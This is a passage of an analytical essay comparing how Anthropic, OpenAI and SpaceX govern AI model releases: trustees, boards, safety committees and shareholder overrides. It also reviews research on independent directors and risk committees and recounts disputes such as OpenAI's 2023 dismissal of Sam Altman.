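The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The founders therefore can't vote a trustee out.

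Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence should weaken as new trustees replace the original ones, but trustees who pick their own successors may pick people who think as they do.

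Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' careers support him, since their expertise is in public health, defense, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, and the empty seat could go to someone who has it. But a trustee's main job is to choose good directors, which doesn't require the ability to read a test log. The lack of AI safety expertise matters more in the few cases where the trust must judge a risk itself.

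### An empty seat on the board

In early October, shortly before the listing, loops found that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so its appointees were three of the six directors rather than a majority. They were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

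The board could therefore split three against three, and under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Dario Amodei would have decided.

Anthropic planned a new certificate for its listing, which may have changed the rule on ties, but the prospectus leaves room for a similar problem. Under its terms, the trust's directors get a majority of the "authorized" seats. These include empty seats, so vacancies could leave the trust's directors without a majority of the directors in office. The trust can restore its majority by filling its seats, but Sharma notes that one seat has additional approval requirements, so the trust can't always do this alone. A trust that wants the power to outvote management should fill empty seats quickly.

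### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Management makes ordinary release decisions. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic prepares Risk Reports that assess the dangers from its models. As part of that process, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Anthropic told investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it, or withhold it from general use.

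Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but Sharma describes its role as helping to oversee model safety and security, which falls short of a veto. When KSL published its report in October, the committee had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both to the board, so neither owes his seat to the founders.

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has often had to decide whether the evidence on a risky product was good enough. That experience is useful for this work, but he also runs a very large company. A committee of two has no majority if its members disagree, and it may get little done if one is away. Two part-time directors are probably too few for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic does.

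As a controlled company, Anthropic was also allowed to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee, where she can influence who becomes a director, at least for the seats that the trust doesn't fill.

Under Delaware law, the full board could still stop any release. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and order management to wait, or dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic doesn't seem to require a board vote before each release, and Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on releases. The directors would have to take the initiative to learn of the danger, call a meeting and act.

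### When the board and the trust must both agree

Anthropic makes an exception when its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a new model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose a similar risk. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Sharma calls this and the policy's other rules "substantive safeguards".

This is real approval power, and Anthropic has applied it to a sensible case. Suppose a competitor releases a model that gives novices some help with making a pathogen, and Anthropic has a similar model whose safeguards aren't yet as strong as it would like. Holding the model back would lose Anthropic customers and might protect nobody, since the competitor's model is already available. This argument for release may be correct, but every developer could use it to justify matching the least careful one,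 and executives who are losing sales have a strong incentive to believe it.

The rule's weakness is that management can influence whether it applies. Management writes the Risk Report, so it could emphasize the company's own safeguards, make the report appear to rely less on what competitors are doing, and conclude that it doesn't need approval. Sharma wants investors to ask who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals, and how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Anthropic could partly address this by letting the safety and risk committee decide whether a report needs approval.

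The rule also helps explain why observers disagree about the trust's power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions are partly right, because the trustees can withhold approval in a narrow set of cases but otherwise have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

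No refusal by Anthropic's board or trust is publicly known. The trustees could report one in the closing commentary they contribute to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. Daniela Amodei wrote in its foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". A sentence in each report on whether the trust had refused or delayed an approval would help.

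### How shareholders can overrule the trust

The trust's power has no expiry date, but shareholders can take it away without the trustees' consent if enough of them vote to do so. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, defended this in 2023 as a failsafe against trustees who misuse their position. At the time, Anthropic kept the required number of votes secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing that number, and that a few large investors such as Amazon and Google might easily reach it.

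Anthropic has answered much of that criticism. It published the trust agreement with its share filing in October 2026. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters. The founders and staff are now best placed to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them.

Employees vote through their Class E stock, which the founders don't receive, so the founders can't cast those votes themselves. Staff who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help weaken the trust. But many of them own valuable stock and work for the founders, and a trust that kept blocking releases would threaten their wealth. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the directors who dismissed him in 2023. Anthropic's staff might do the same for their founders, particularly if the founders said the trustees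 were putting the company's survival at risk.

According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. This sensibly prevents a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but a researcher who leaves for another AI company over a safety dispute also loses a vote that might have protected the trust.

Frazier views the whole arrangement more favorably, calling it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". Stokel-Walker notes that changing the structure would need wide agreement. An alliance of founders and employees is harder to assemble than the majority one founder holds at SpaceX, but how much this protects the trust depends on whether the two groups would ever disagree.

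### Who can go to court for the trust

If Anthropic's management ignored the trust agreement, the trustees, the company itself, or the founders, through their Class F share, could sue to enforce it. According to Sharma, outside investors could sue only if they, alone or as a group, had held at least 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year, and they would have to stay above 10% until the lawsuit ended. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

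If two-thirds of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares carry votes, a 10% holding would be worth about $94 billion at the offering price. Even an investor who had bought every share in the offering might fall short of 10%. Anyone who first bought stock at the listing also can't qualify before November 2027. Several large index funds could reach 10% together, but they rarely sue the companies they invest in.

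The threshold applies only to enforcing the trust agreement, not to lawsuits over the directors' balancing duty. It has a reasonable purpose, since it stops a competitor or hostile investor from buying a few shares and tying up the trust in court. But it leaves the trust's defense mostly to insiders. If the trustees, the company and the founders all accepted a breach, the public shareholders would have little chance of enforcing the agreement.

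### What happens after Anthropic's founders leave

Anthropic has planned for the end of its founders' control. Once their share disappears, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Investors could then replace only some of the directors in any one year. Most large US companies have abandoned such boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders, but that may help a director who has just blocked a profitable release.

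The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The quality of the trustees would then matter even more, because there would be no committed founders to make up for a weak board.

Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone who didn't share its mission gained control of the trust's stock. The company's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose, but those rules are fairly easy to satisfy, so they offer modest protection.

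### SpaceX and Musk's control of the board

SpaceX's structure is much simpler. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to the company's prospectus. He can propose a release from its AI division, approve it as chief executive, and chair the board meeting where directors discuss it.

Elon Musk also elects SpaceX's directors. Even if he sold enough stock to lose his majority of the combined votes, he would still pick most of them as long as he kept most of the Class B votes. Anthropic also reserves a majority of its board for one class of stock, but it gave that class to trustees with no financial stake, while SpaceX gave its class to Musk and a few insiders.

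SpaceX had no publicly known committee for AI or safety when it listed. The board could ask its audit committee to review AI releases, as many large companies do. But Musk's directors could end that arrangement at any time.

Under Texas law, the full board could still vote to hold a model back. But Musk could ignore the vote without fear of dismissal and could replace the directors at the next election.

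California's SB 53 gives SpaceX a reason to formalize its decisions, since the company very likely meets the law's revenue and computing power thresholds. But the penalties are tiny for a company of its size.

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Musk will be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholders' approval. Concentrated control helps accountability in one way, because everyone knows who is responsible for a bad release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each decision to have a single named owner, and SpaceX comes closer to that than a company with several overlapping bodies. But nobody at SpaceX has a secure position from which to challenge Musk.

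### The same dangerous model at each company

Suppose each company has a new model that has passed all its internal tests. A week before launch, an outside tester shows that the model can guide a novice through an attack on a water system, but the chief executive still wants to release it.

At OpenAI, the committee could halt the launch even though the model had met the company's thresholds. If the committee still has four members, three would need to agree. Altman would then have to wait until the committee was satisfied.

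At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee could question the two executives who had approved the launch and ask the full board to meet, where four votes would stop the launch. The trust could threaten to replace directors who refused to act, though a week is very little time for that. If the case for launching depended heavily on similar models already being available, Anthropic would need approval from both the board and the trust.

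At SpaceX, a worried director could ask the board to vote, but most of the directors would owe their seats to Musk. The director's most effective option might be to resign publicly, as Axon's advisers did.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides on a release | Altman or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Musk or executives who report to him |
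| Who can stop it | The Safety and Security Committee | The full board, and also the trust if the case for release relies heavily on other developers' risks | The full board |
| Power of the safety committee | Veto | Oversight | No such committee known at the time of listing |
| Who can override a refusal | Nobody in management, though the foundation's board could try to replace the members | The board can reverse its own decision, and founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Musk can replace the directors |
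| Who appoints the people who can stop it | The foundation's board | The trust appoints four of seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three | Musk |
| What protects the arrangement | Agreements with California and Delaware | The trust's special share and the trust agreement | Nothing beyond directors' ordinary legal powers |
| Known use of the power to stop a release | Kolter declined to say in 2025 | None publicly known | None publicly known |

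## What studies show about independent directors and risk committees

No board committee at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX is publicly known to have blocked an AI deployment, so evidence on whether independent directors restrain executives has to come from other companies. Researchers have compared the profits of companies with different boards, read the minutes of private meetings and counted directors' votes. Most of this work measures returns to shareholders, and very little measures harm to anyone else.

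### Companies choose their own boards

The best-known study of large US companies, Bhagat and Black's *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (1998), found that companies with more independent boards did no better than others. It compared the 1991 boards of 934 companies with their results from 1985 to 1995, measuring independence as the percentage of independent directors minus the percentage of company insiders. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no evidence that this helped. Bhagat and Black also pointed out that 11 of the 14 directors at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, were independent.

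These results don't show that independent directors are useless, because the companies chose their own boards. Suppose a healthy company run by insiders earns 6% on its assets. A troubled one earns 2% and appoints independent directors, who raise its return to 4%. A researcher who compared the two companies afterwards would find that the one with the independent board earned less.

In a survey of research on boards, Hermalin and Weisbach distinguish two explanations for correlations between board structure and profits. Some companies may have the wrong board and would do better with a different one. Or each company may have a board that suits its circumstances, and those circumstances also affect its profits. In that case, the correlation would exist even if changing the board achieved nothing.

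The correlation between board independence and company performance isn't stable. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013), which covers 1998 to 2007, found that greater board independence was correlated with worse operating performance before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and with better performance afterwards. This is probably because the new rules changed which companies had independent boards, rather than because directors suddenly became better at their jobs.

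Researchers will face the same problem when they study AI companies. A founder who worries about safety is more likely to accept a strong committee, and would probably have fewer accidents even without one. But a company may set up a committee after a scandal, as Nvidia did, and then look worse than companies that never needed one.

### When the law forced boards to change

A law that changes the boards of some companies but not similar ones gives better evidence, because the companies didn't choose the change. South Korea passed one in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Companies with assets above 2 trillion won (about $2 billion) had to fill half of their board seats with outside directors, who don't work for the company. They also needed a committee to nominate outside directors and an audit committee with an outside chair. Smaller companies had to fill only a quarter of their seats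 with outside directors.

Black and Kim (2011), in *The effect of board structure on firm value*, mainly compared the share prices of 54 larger Korean companies with those of 47 mid-sized ones while the government was announcing the rules. From June to August 1999, the larger companies' shares gained about 15% relative to the mid-sized companies' shares, and the gap in value lasted at least until the end of 2004. Large companies in six other East Asian economies had no similar gain that summer, and the Korean companies' profits didn't suddenly improve. Smaller Korean companies that adopted the changes voluntarily also became more valuable.

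This is the most encouraging study for the proposed AI committee, partly because many of the large companies belonged to *chaebol*, business groups that a founding family usually controls. The main chaebol association opposed the rules. Black and Kim see large companies' opposition as a sign that the people who controlled them didn't expect to gain overall. Some of the 15% may therefore have been money that controlling families could no longer take from other shareholders.

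That also limits what the study shows about AI, since outside investors might lose money when directors stop a dangerous release. The law also required the new committees, so the Korean families couldn't abolish them, whereas a founder could often abolish an AI committee.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules forced many companies to add independent directors. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding them improved performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it when learning was hard. They measured this difficulty by how many financial analysts covered a company, how much the analysts' forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts were.

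In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues estimated the effect of raising outside directors' share of the board by ten percentage points, or about one director on a typical board of ten. Annual return on assets rose by nearly 3 percentage points at companies where information was easy for outsiders to get, and fell by nearly 4 points where it was hard to get. It would be surprising if one extra director usually made that much difference.

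Duchin and colleagues relied on the assumption that companies that didn't yet meet the new rules would have to change their boards more than companies that did. But when Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, compared only companies that had been similar beforehand, failing to meet the rules no longer predicted how much a board changed. The two groups' results or other important characteristics had also been changing differently before the rules were introduced. It is still plausible that outsiders need information that is easy to get, but Duchin and colleagues' study is weak evidence for it.

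If the idea is right, it matters a great deal for AI companies, whose models are hard for outsiders to understand. Analysts' forecasts measure uncertainty about profits, not safety, so the study can't be used to estimate how large the problem would be. A committee's own technical staff could reduce the problem.

Bowen and Taillard (2025) studied the same exchange rules by comparing companies that complied in different ways. Some could reclassify an existing director, such as a former employee who had left more than three years earlier, as independent. Others had to replace directors. Return on assets at the companies that replaced directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to those that reclassified them, and overhead costs were higher and workers less productive. Bowen and Taillard think the companies that replaced directors lost people who understood the business.

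Atanasov and Black found problems in other papers that used these rules, but Bowen and Taillard report that the two groups they compared followed similar trends before 2002. Bowen and Taillard's result supports giving one or two seats on an AI committee to experts with limited ties to the company. A board that stopped unsafe but profitable projects would also lower the return on assets, so the result doesn't show that independent directors are bad at preventing harm.

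The Korean and US results may differ because the US companies started with more independent directors. Few Korean companies had any outside directors before 1998, while about three-quarters of the US companies in the 2007 draft already had an independent majority in 2000. The first few independent directors may add more value than the next few. A newly listed company whose founder picked the whole board is closer to the Korean case.

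### How often directors say no

Minutes of board meetings are more direct evidence than profits of whether directors restrain anyone. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of full minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies. The government fully owned nine of them and held about half of each of the other two. The minutes recorded what everyone said in 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

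The boards departed from the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of votes, usually by changing part of it and approving the rest. On business questions, as opposed to matters such as pay, the figure was 1%. Management gave the boards more than one option in only 1% of cases.

In 63% of meetings, however, the directors asked for more information, took some initiative or voted against the chief executive's wishes. At least two chief executives also left under pressure from their boards, although in one case the public announcement simply thanked him for his contribution.

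Two of the boards thought the annual budget was much too large. One made its chief executive prepare a smaller one. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive said that interfering with it was close to a vote of no confidence. A founder could use the same tactic on an AI committee by threatening to leave, and it might work better if investors consider the founder irreplaceable.

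The minutes also show how an important decision can bypass directors. When one company needed a new strategic partner, its chief executive chose one and told the board as an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI committee without approval power could easily learn about a release the same way.

These directors had some advantages over those at a founder's company. Government ministers appointed them, the chief executive couldn't sit on the board, and the directors earned a fixed fee for each meeting. They didn't owe their seats to the person whose proposals they were judging, but they still rarely rejected one. The sample is small, though, and directors at state companies may care less about their company's results than directors who own shares. The minutes also leave out private conversations, in which a director might have persuaded the chief executive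 to drop an idea.

China provides a much larger sample because its listed companies must disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors’ Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 878,193 proposals at 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019. At least one director dissented on 2,394 of them, or about one in 367.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, examined 859 disputed proposals from 2004 to 2012. More than two-thirds had a single dissenter, and dissent rarely stopped a proposal. A typical board had nine directors, only three of them independent, so the independent directors couldn't win a vote by themselves. A committee with approval power would avoid this problem because only its members would vote.

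Even when dissent failed, media coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level that week, and its share price fell by an average of 2.6%. Banks also became less willing to lend to it, and regulators took more enforcement action. Investors were probably reacting to the problem the dissent revealed as well as to the dispute.

Publishing an AI committee's votes could therefore put pressure on a founder who can outvote everyone. But the effect might be smaller at a company like SpaceX, where the founder doesn't need other shareholders' votes and investors already know he makes the decisions.

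### Refusals that never appear in the record

These numbers may understate how willing directors are to oppose management. Jiang and colleagues note that managers who want to avoid dissent are less likely to bring a dubious proposal to directors who would oppose it. A strict committee could therefore refuse very few proposals, because management doesn't submit the ones it expects the committee to reject.

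Suppose the managers of two AI companies each plan 100 releases, ten of which are dangerous. One company has a weak committee that catches only one dangerous release in ten. The other has a strict committee that would catch all ten, so its managers fix or drop nine of them beforehand and mistakenly submit only one.

| | Weak committee | Strict committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safe releases proposed | 90 | 90 |
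| Dangerous releases proposed | 10 | 1 |
| Releases refused | 1 | 1 |
| Share of proposals refused | 1% | 1.1% |
| Dangerous releases that go ahead | 9 | 0 |

The two committees have almost the same record of refusals, but one lets through nine dangerous releases and the other none. A count of refusals from OpenAI's safety committee would therefore be hard to interpret, even if the company published one, because a count of zero could mean either that executives respect the committee or that it does nothing.

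A weak committee can also use deterrence as an excuse by claiming to prevent problems that nobody sees. The claim is easier to believe if there is evidence that managers who expected a refusal delayed launches to fix problems, changed their plans after questions from the committee's staff, or withdrew proposals before a vote. The Israeli minutes contain some evidence of this kind, such as requests for more information. An AI company could keep a similar record of drafts and let an outside evaluator compare what management first wanted to release with what it eventually proposed.

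Researchers can partly avoid both problems by comparing directors who vote on the same proposal, as Jiang and colleagues did. Differences between companies or proposals therefore couldn't explain their results. The method can show which directors are more willing to dissent, but not how many bad proposals a board prevents. It also leaves out every proposal the directors agreed on.

### What makes directors willing to dissent

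Independent directors in China can serve only two three-year terms at a company. Jiang and colleagues found that those in their second term, who no longer needed management's support to keep their seats, dissented more often than first-term directors on the same board. This is some of the best evidence for giving members of an AI committee one long term that a founder can't renew.

Dissent was also rarer at companies where the largest shareholder owned more of the stock. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because powerful shareholders have more influence over who becomes a director. Owners with a large stake may also make fewer proposals worth opposing, because they lose more from bad decisions. Dissent was more common where the next-largest shareholders had concentrated holdings. A founder's company might therefore benefit from a few large outside investors who pay attention to the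 committee.

Younger directors and those with strong reputations dissented more. Jiang and colleagues also found that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards than directors who had gone along with management. But another Chinese study, *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, found that vigilant directors tended to lose board seats, even though investors valued them. Its explanation is that companies may prefer directors who don't watch them closely. If so, a member of an AI committee who blocked a founder's release might earn the public's respect but struggle to get another board seat.

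Fear of punishment also affects how directors vote. China's securities regulator can fine directors for negligence or ban them from the market. Ding and colleagues found that after the regulator punished a director, those who had served on a board with that person became about twice as likely to vote against management as directors with no such connection. The effect lasted for several years. It was stronger when the two directors had the same professional background, and at companies where penalties were more likely.

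The rate is still low after doubling, but the finding is relevant to where AI companies incorporate. Texas and Delaware have made it harder to hold directors liable, which may weaken one of the reasons directors have to refuse a founder. However, penalties would encourage the right kind of caution only if they covered the right risks.

### Bank risk committees

Banks offer a closer comparison with AI companies, because a bank's failure can harm many people who own none of its shares. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive paid well relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee met often and had experienced members. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less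 exposure to extreme losses during it. High scores were also linked to lower risk over the longer period from 1995 to 2010.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), by Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye, found that establishing a risk committee didn't, on average, reduce a bank's risk. Many large US banks had set one up before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required it. Stulz and his co-authors argue that the finding doesn't make the committees worthless, because their job is to help a bank take the right amount of risk, which may be more than it already takes.

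The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's score depended heavily on the status of the chief risk officer, who works at the bank every day, while Stulz and his co-authors studied what changed when a board created a risk committee. A bank can set up a committee of part-time directors without giving its risk staff more authority. The committee may then receive better reports while the bank's risks stay the same.

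The banks chose how much authority to give their risk officers. A cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. The score would then partly measure that caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this statistically, but the possibility is hard to rule out.

For an AI company, the studies suggest that a committee would do more good if the head of safety had high rank, good pay and direct access to the directors. They provide less evidence about a power to block releases, because bank risk committees mostly oversee and advise. Banks also have government supervisors who can order them to reduce their risks, and a founder has more reason to listen to a committee if a regulator might step in otherwise.

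Shareholder returns can be a misleading measure of a board. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, partly because they raised more money by selling new shares. That made the companies safer for lenders at the expense of existing shareholders, so the more independent boards may have been better for everyone except those shareholders.

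The same study gives some support to the worry that outside investors want too much risk. Companies with more institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it.

### Founders with more votes than shares

Research on dual-class companies is mostly about whether founders use their extra votes at other shareholders' expense. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) measured the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the company. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that lowered their own value. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.

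The likely reason is that insiders whose voting power far exceeds their ownership can make decisions without bearing much of the cost. The gap is about 41 percentage points for Musk at SpaceX and at least 40 points for Anthropic's founders together. The founders' gap will grow to at least 48 points if they give away as much stock as they have promised. If each company lost $100 million after a bad release, Musk would bear about $42 million, and Anthropic's founders would together bear about $10 million.

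The two companies look surprisingly similar by this measure because it leaves out important differences. Anthropic's founders must act together, and a trust elects most of the board. Founders who give away their shares also have less to gain from a profitable but dangerous release. The study covered an older group of companies whose insiders had chosen to have extra votes, so other differences between those companies might explain part of the pattern.

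Founder control may be less harmful when a company is young. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar companies whose shares had equal votes. Investors tended to value the dual-class companies more highly when they first listed, but this advantage faded as the companies aged. This fits both the claim that a founder's vision is most valuable early on and the pension funds' request that SpaceX end its unequal votes within seven years. But the early years may be the most dangerous for AI safety, so a limit on founder control that starts after seven years could come too late.

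Founders have also become better at keeping control. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022), in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, attribute the growth of dual-class listings mainly to founder-controlled companies. Founders kept the widest gap between their votes and their equity when they had the most bargaining power, and plentiful private funding strengthened their position. They were also less likely to accept an end date for their extra votes. The AI founders with the most bargaining power may therefore be the least likely to accept a committee they can't control.

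The most relevant question is whether independent directors make a difference at a company that somebody already dominates. *Dominant Shareholders, Corporate Boards, and Corporate Value* (Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell, 2008) studied 799 companies with a dominant shareholder in 22 countries. Those with a larger share of independent directors tended to be worth more, especially where laws protected investors poorly. This agrees with the Korean evidence. However, the dominant shareholders chose these boards, and an owner who already planned to treat investors fairly had little to lose by appointing independent directors. The directors may therefore have been a sign of good behavior more than a cause of it.

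### Why AI committees will be hard to study

The surveys by ISS and Glass Lewis count how many boards say they oversee AI. They don't test whether those boards' companies have fewer accidents, delay more releases or catch more problems. Most of the committees are also very new, and companies that take AI oversight seriously may report more incidents because they look for them.

Researchers may never be able to show statistically whether strong committees prevent accidents at the most advanced AI developers, because there are so few of these companies. Suppose that six developers have a strong committee and six have none, and that a committee halves the chance of a serious accident from 10% a year to 5%. Over five years, the six without a committee would have three accidents in total on average, and the six with one would have one or two. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

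Researchers could get evidence sooner by studying smaller failures, because each company would have far more test results than accidents. They could count how often outside testers found a serious flaw after management had declared a model ready, and how often the company then delayed the release. They could also compare these counts before and after a company gave a committee more power, though that comparison would still be limited because the founder would have chosen when to make the change.

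## What happened when directors opposed a founder

Open disputes between directors and founders are too rare to analyze statistically, but court records and testimony show how each side used its power in a few of them. These disputes concerned a chief executive's dismissal, mergers, pay and personal conduct, and none began with a committee blocking a dangerous product. These cases probably overstate how often directors lose, because disputes in which the founder quietly gives way go unreported.

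### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had unusual formal power. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, and they didn't answer to shareholders (Confino, 2023). Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no vote. Altman was one of six directors and had no voting shares to use against the others.

On Friday, November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman. Three of the four were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who later joined OpenAI's safety committee; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. At the other directors' request, he had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according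 to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of the trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Toner testified that there was no single cause, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Newsday, 2026). She had earlier said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By her account, he was angry that she had co-written a paper portraying Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman disputed these accounts at the trial and said he was honest and trustworthy.

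By Monday night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Many of them also had money at stake. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the sale almost certainly wouldn't happen without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the revolt came from loyalty to Altman and how much from concern about the shares.

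Microsoft made the threat credible by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Within a day of the dismissal, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them, according to The American Bazaar. The directors had not warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the dismissal. He testified that he worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Some investors also explored suing the board.

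The directors held out over the weekend and appointed a new interim chief executive, but Sutskever then signed the staff letter himself. He later testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer on the new board, according to CIO Dive.

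The directors could lawfully have refused to rehire Altman, since nobody had outvoted them or overruled them in court. But refusing might have left them in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

### What the later review found

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

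WilmerHale also criticized the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, a warning to important partners or a chance for him to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

A committee of the board formed as part of Altman's return commissioned this review, and the public has seen only a summary. But the review's finding on the cause fits the former directors' testimony, which was mostly about honesty.

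Trust and safety are hard to separate, though, because directors can't judge a release if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about it. Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The trial didn't settle whether Altman had done this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

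Delaying one release disrupts a company much less than dismissing its chief executive. Employees keep their jobs and their leader, and they may agree with the delay. But a popular chief executive could threaten to resign over it, and the committee would then face a revolt like the one at OpenAI. Three days after the OpenAI board dismissed its chief executive, employees were still complaining that it had not clearly said why. The directors' experience suggests that a committee should gather its evidence before it acts and be ready to explain its decision to staff the same day.

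### CBS and its controlling shareholder

Shari Redstone, the controlling shareholder of the television company CBS, inherited her position instead of founding the company. Through her family's holding company, National Amusements, she effectively controlled 79.6% of the votes with 10.3% of the equity, according to *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al.* (Bouchard, 2018). National Amusements had chosen three of CBS's fourteen directors. Although CBS was a controlled company, it had told investors every year since 2005 that a majority of its directors would be independent.

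Redstone wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which her family also controlled. On May 13, 2018, a special committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for other shareholders. The directors feared she would respond by replacing them, so they planned to reduce her voting power first.

Most CBS shares had no vote. The committee wanted the board to give all shareholders new voting shares in proportion to what they already owned. This would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to 17% without changing anyone's financial stake. The directors argued that CBS's certificate of incorporation let them do this, but Redstone's side disagreed. The directors promised that the plan wouldn't take effect unless the courts approved it.

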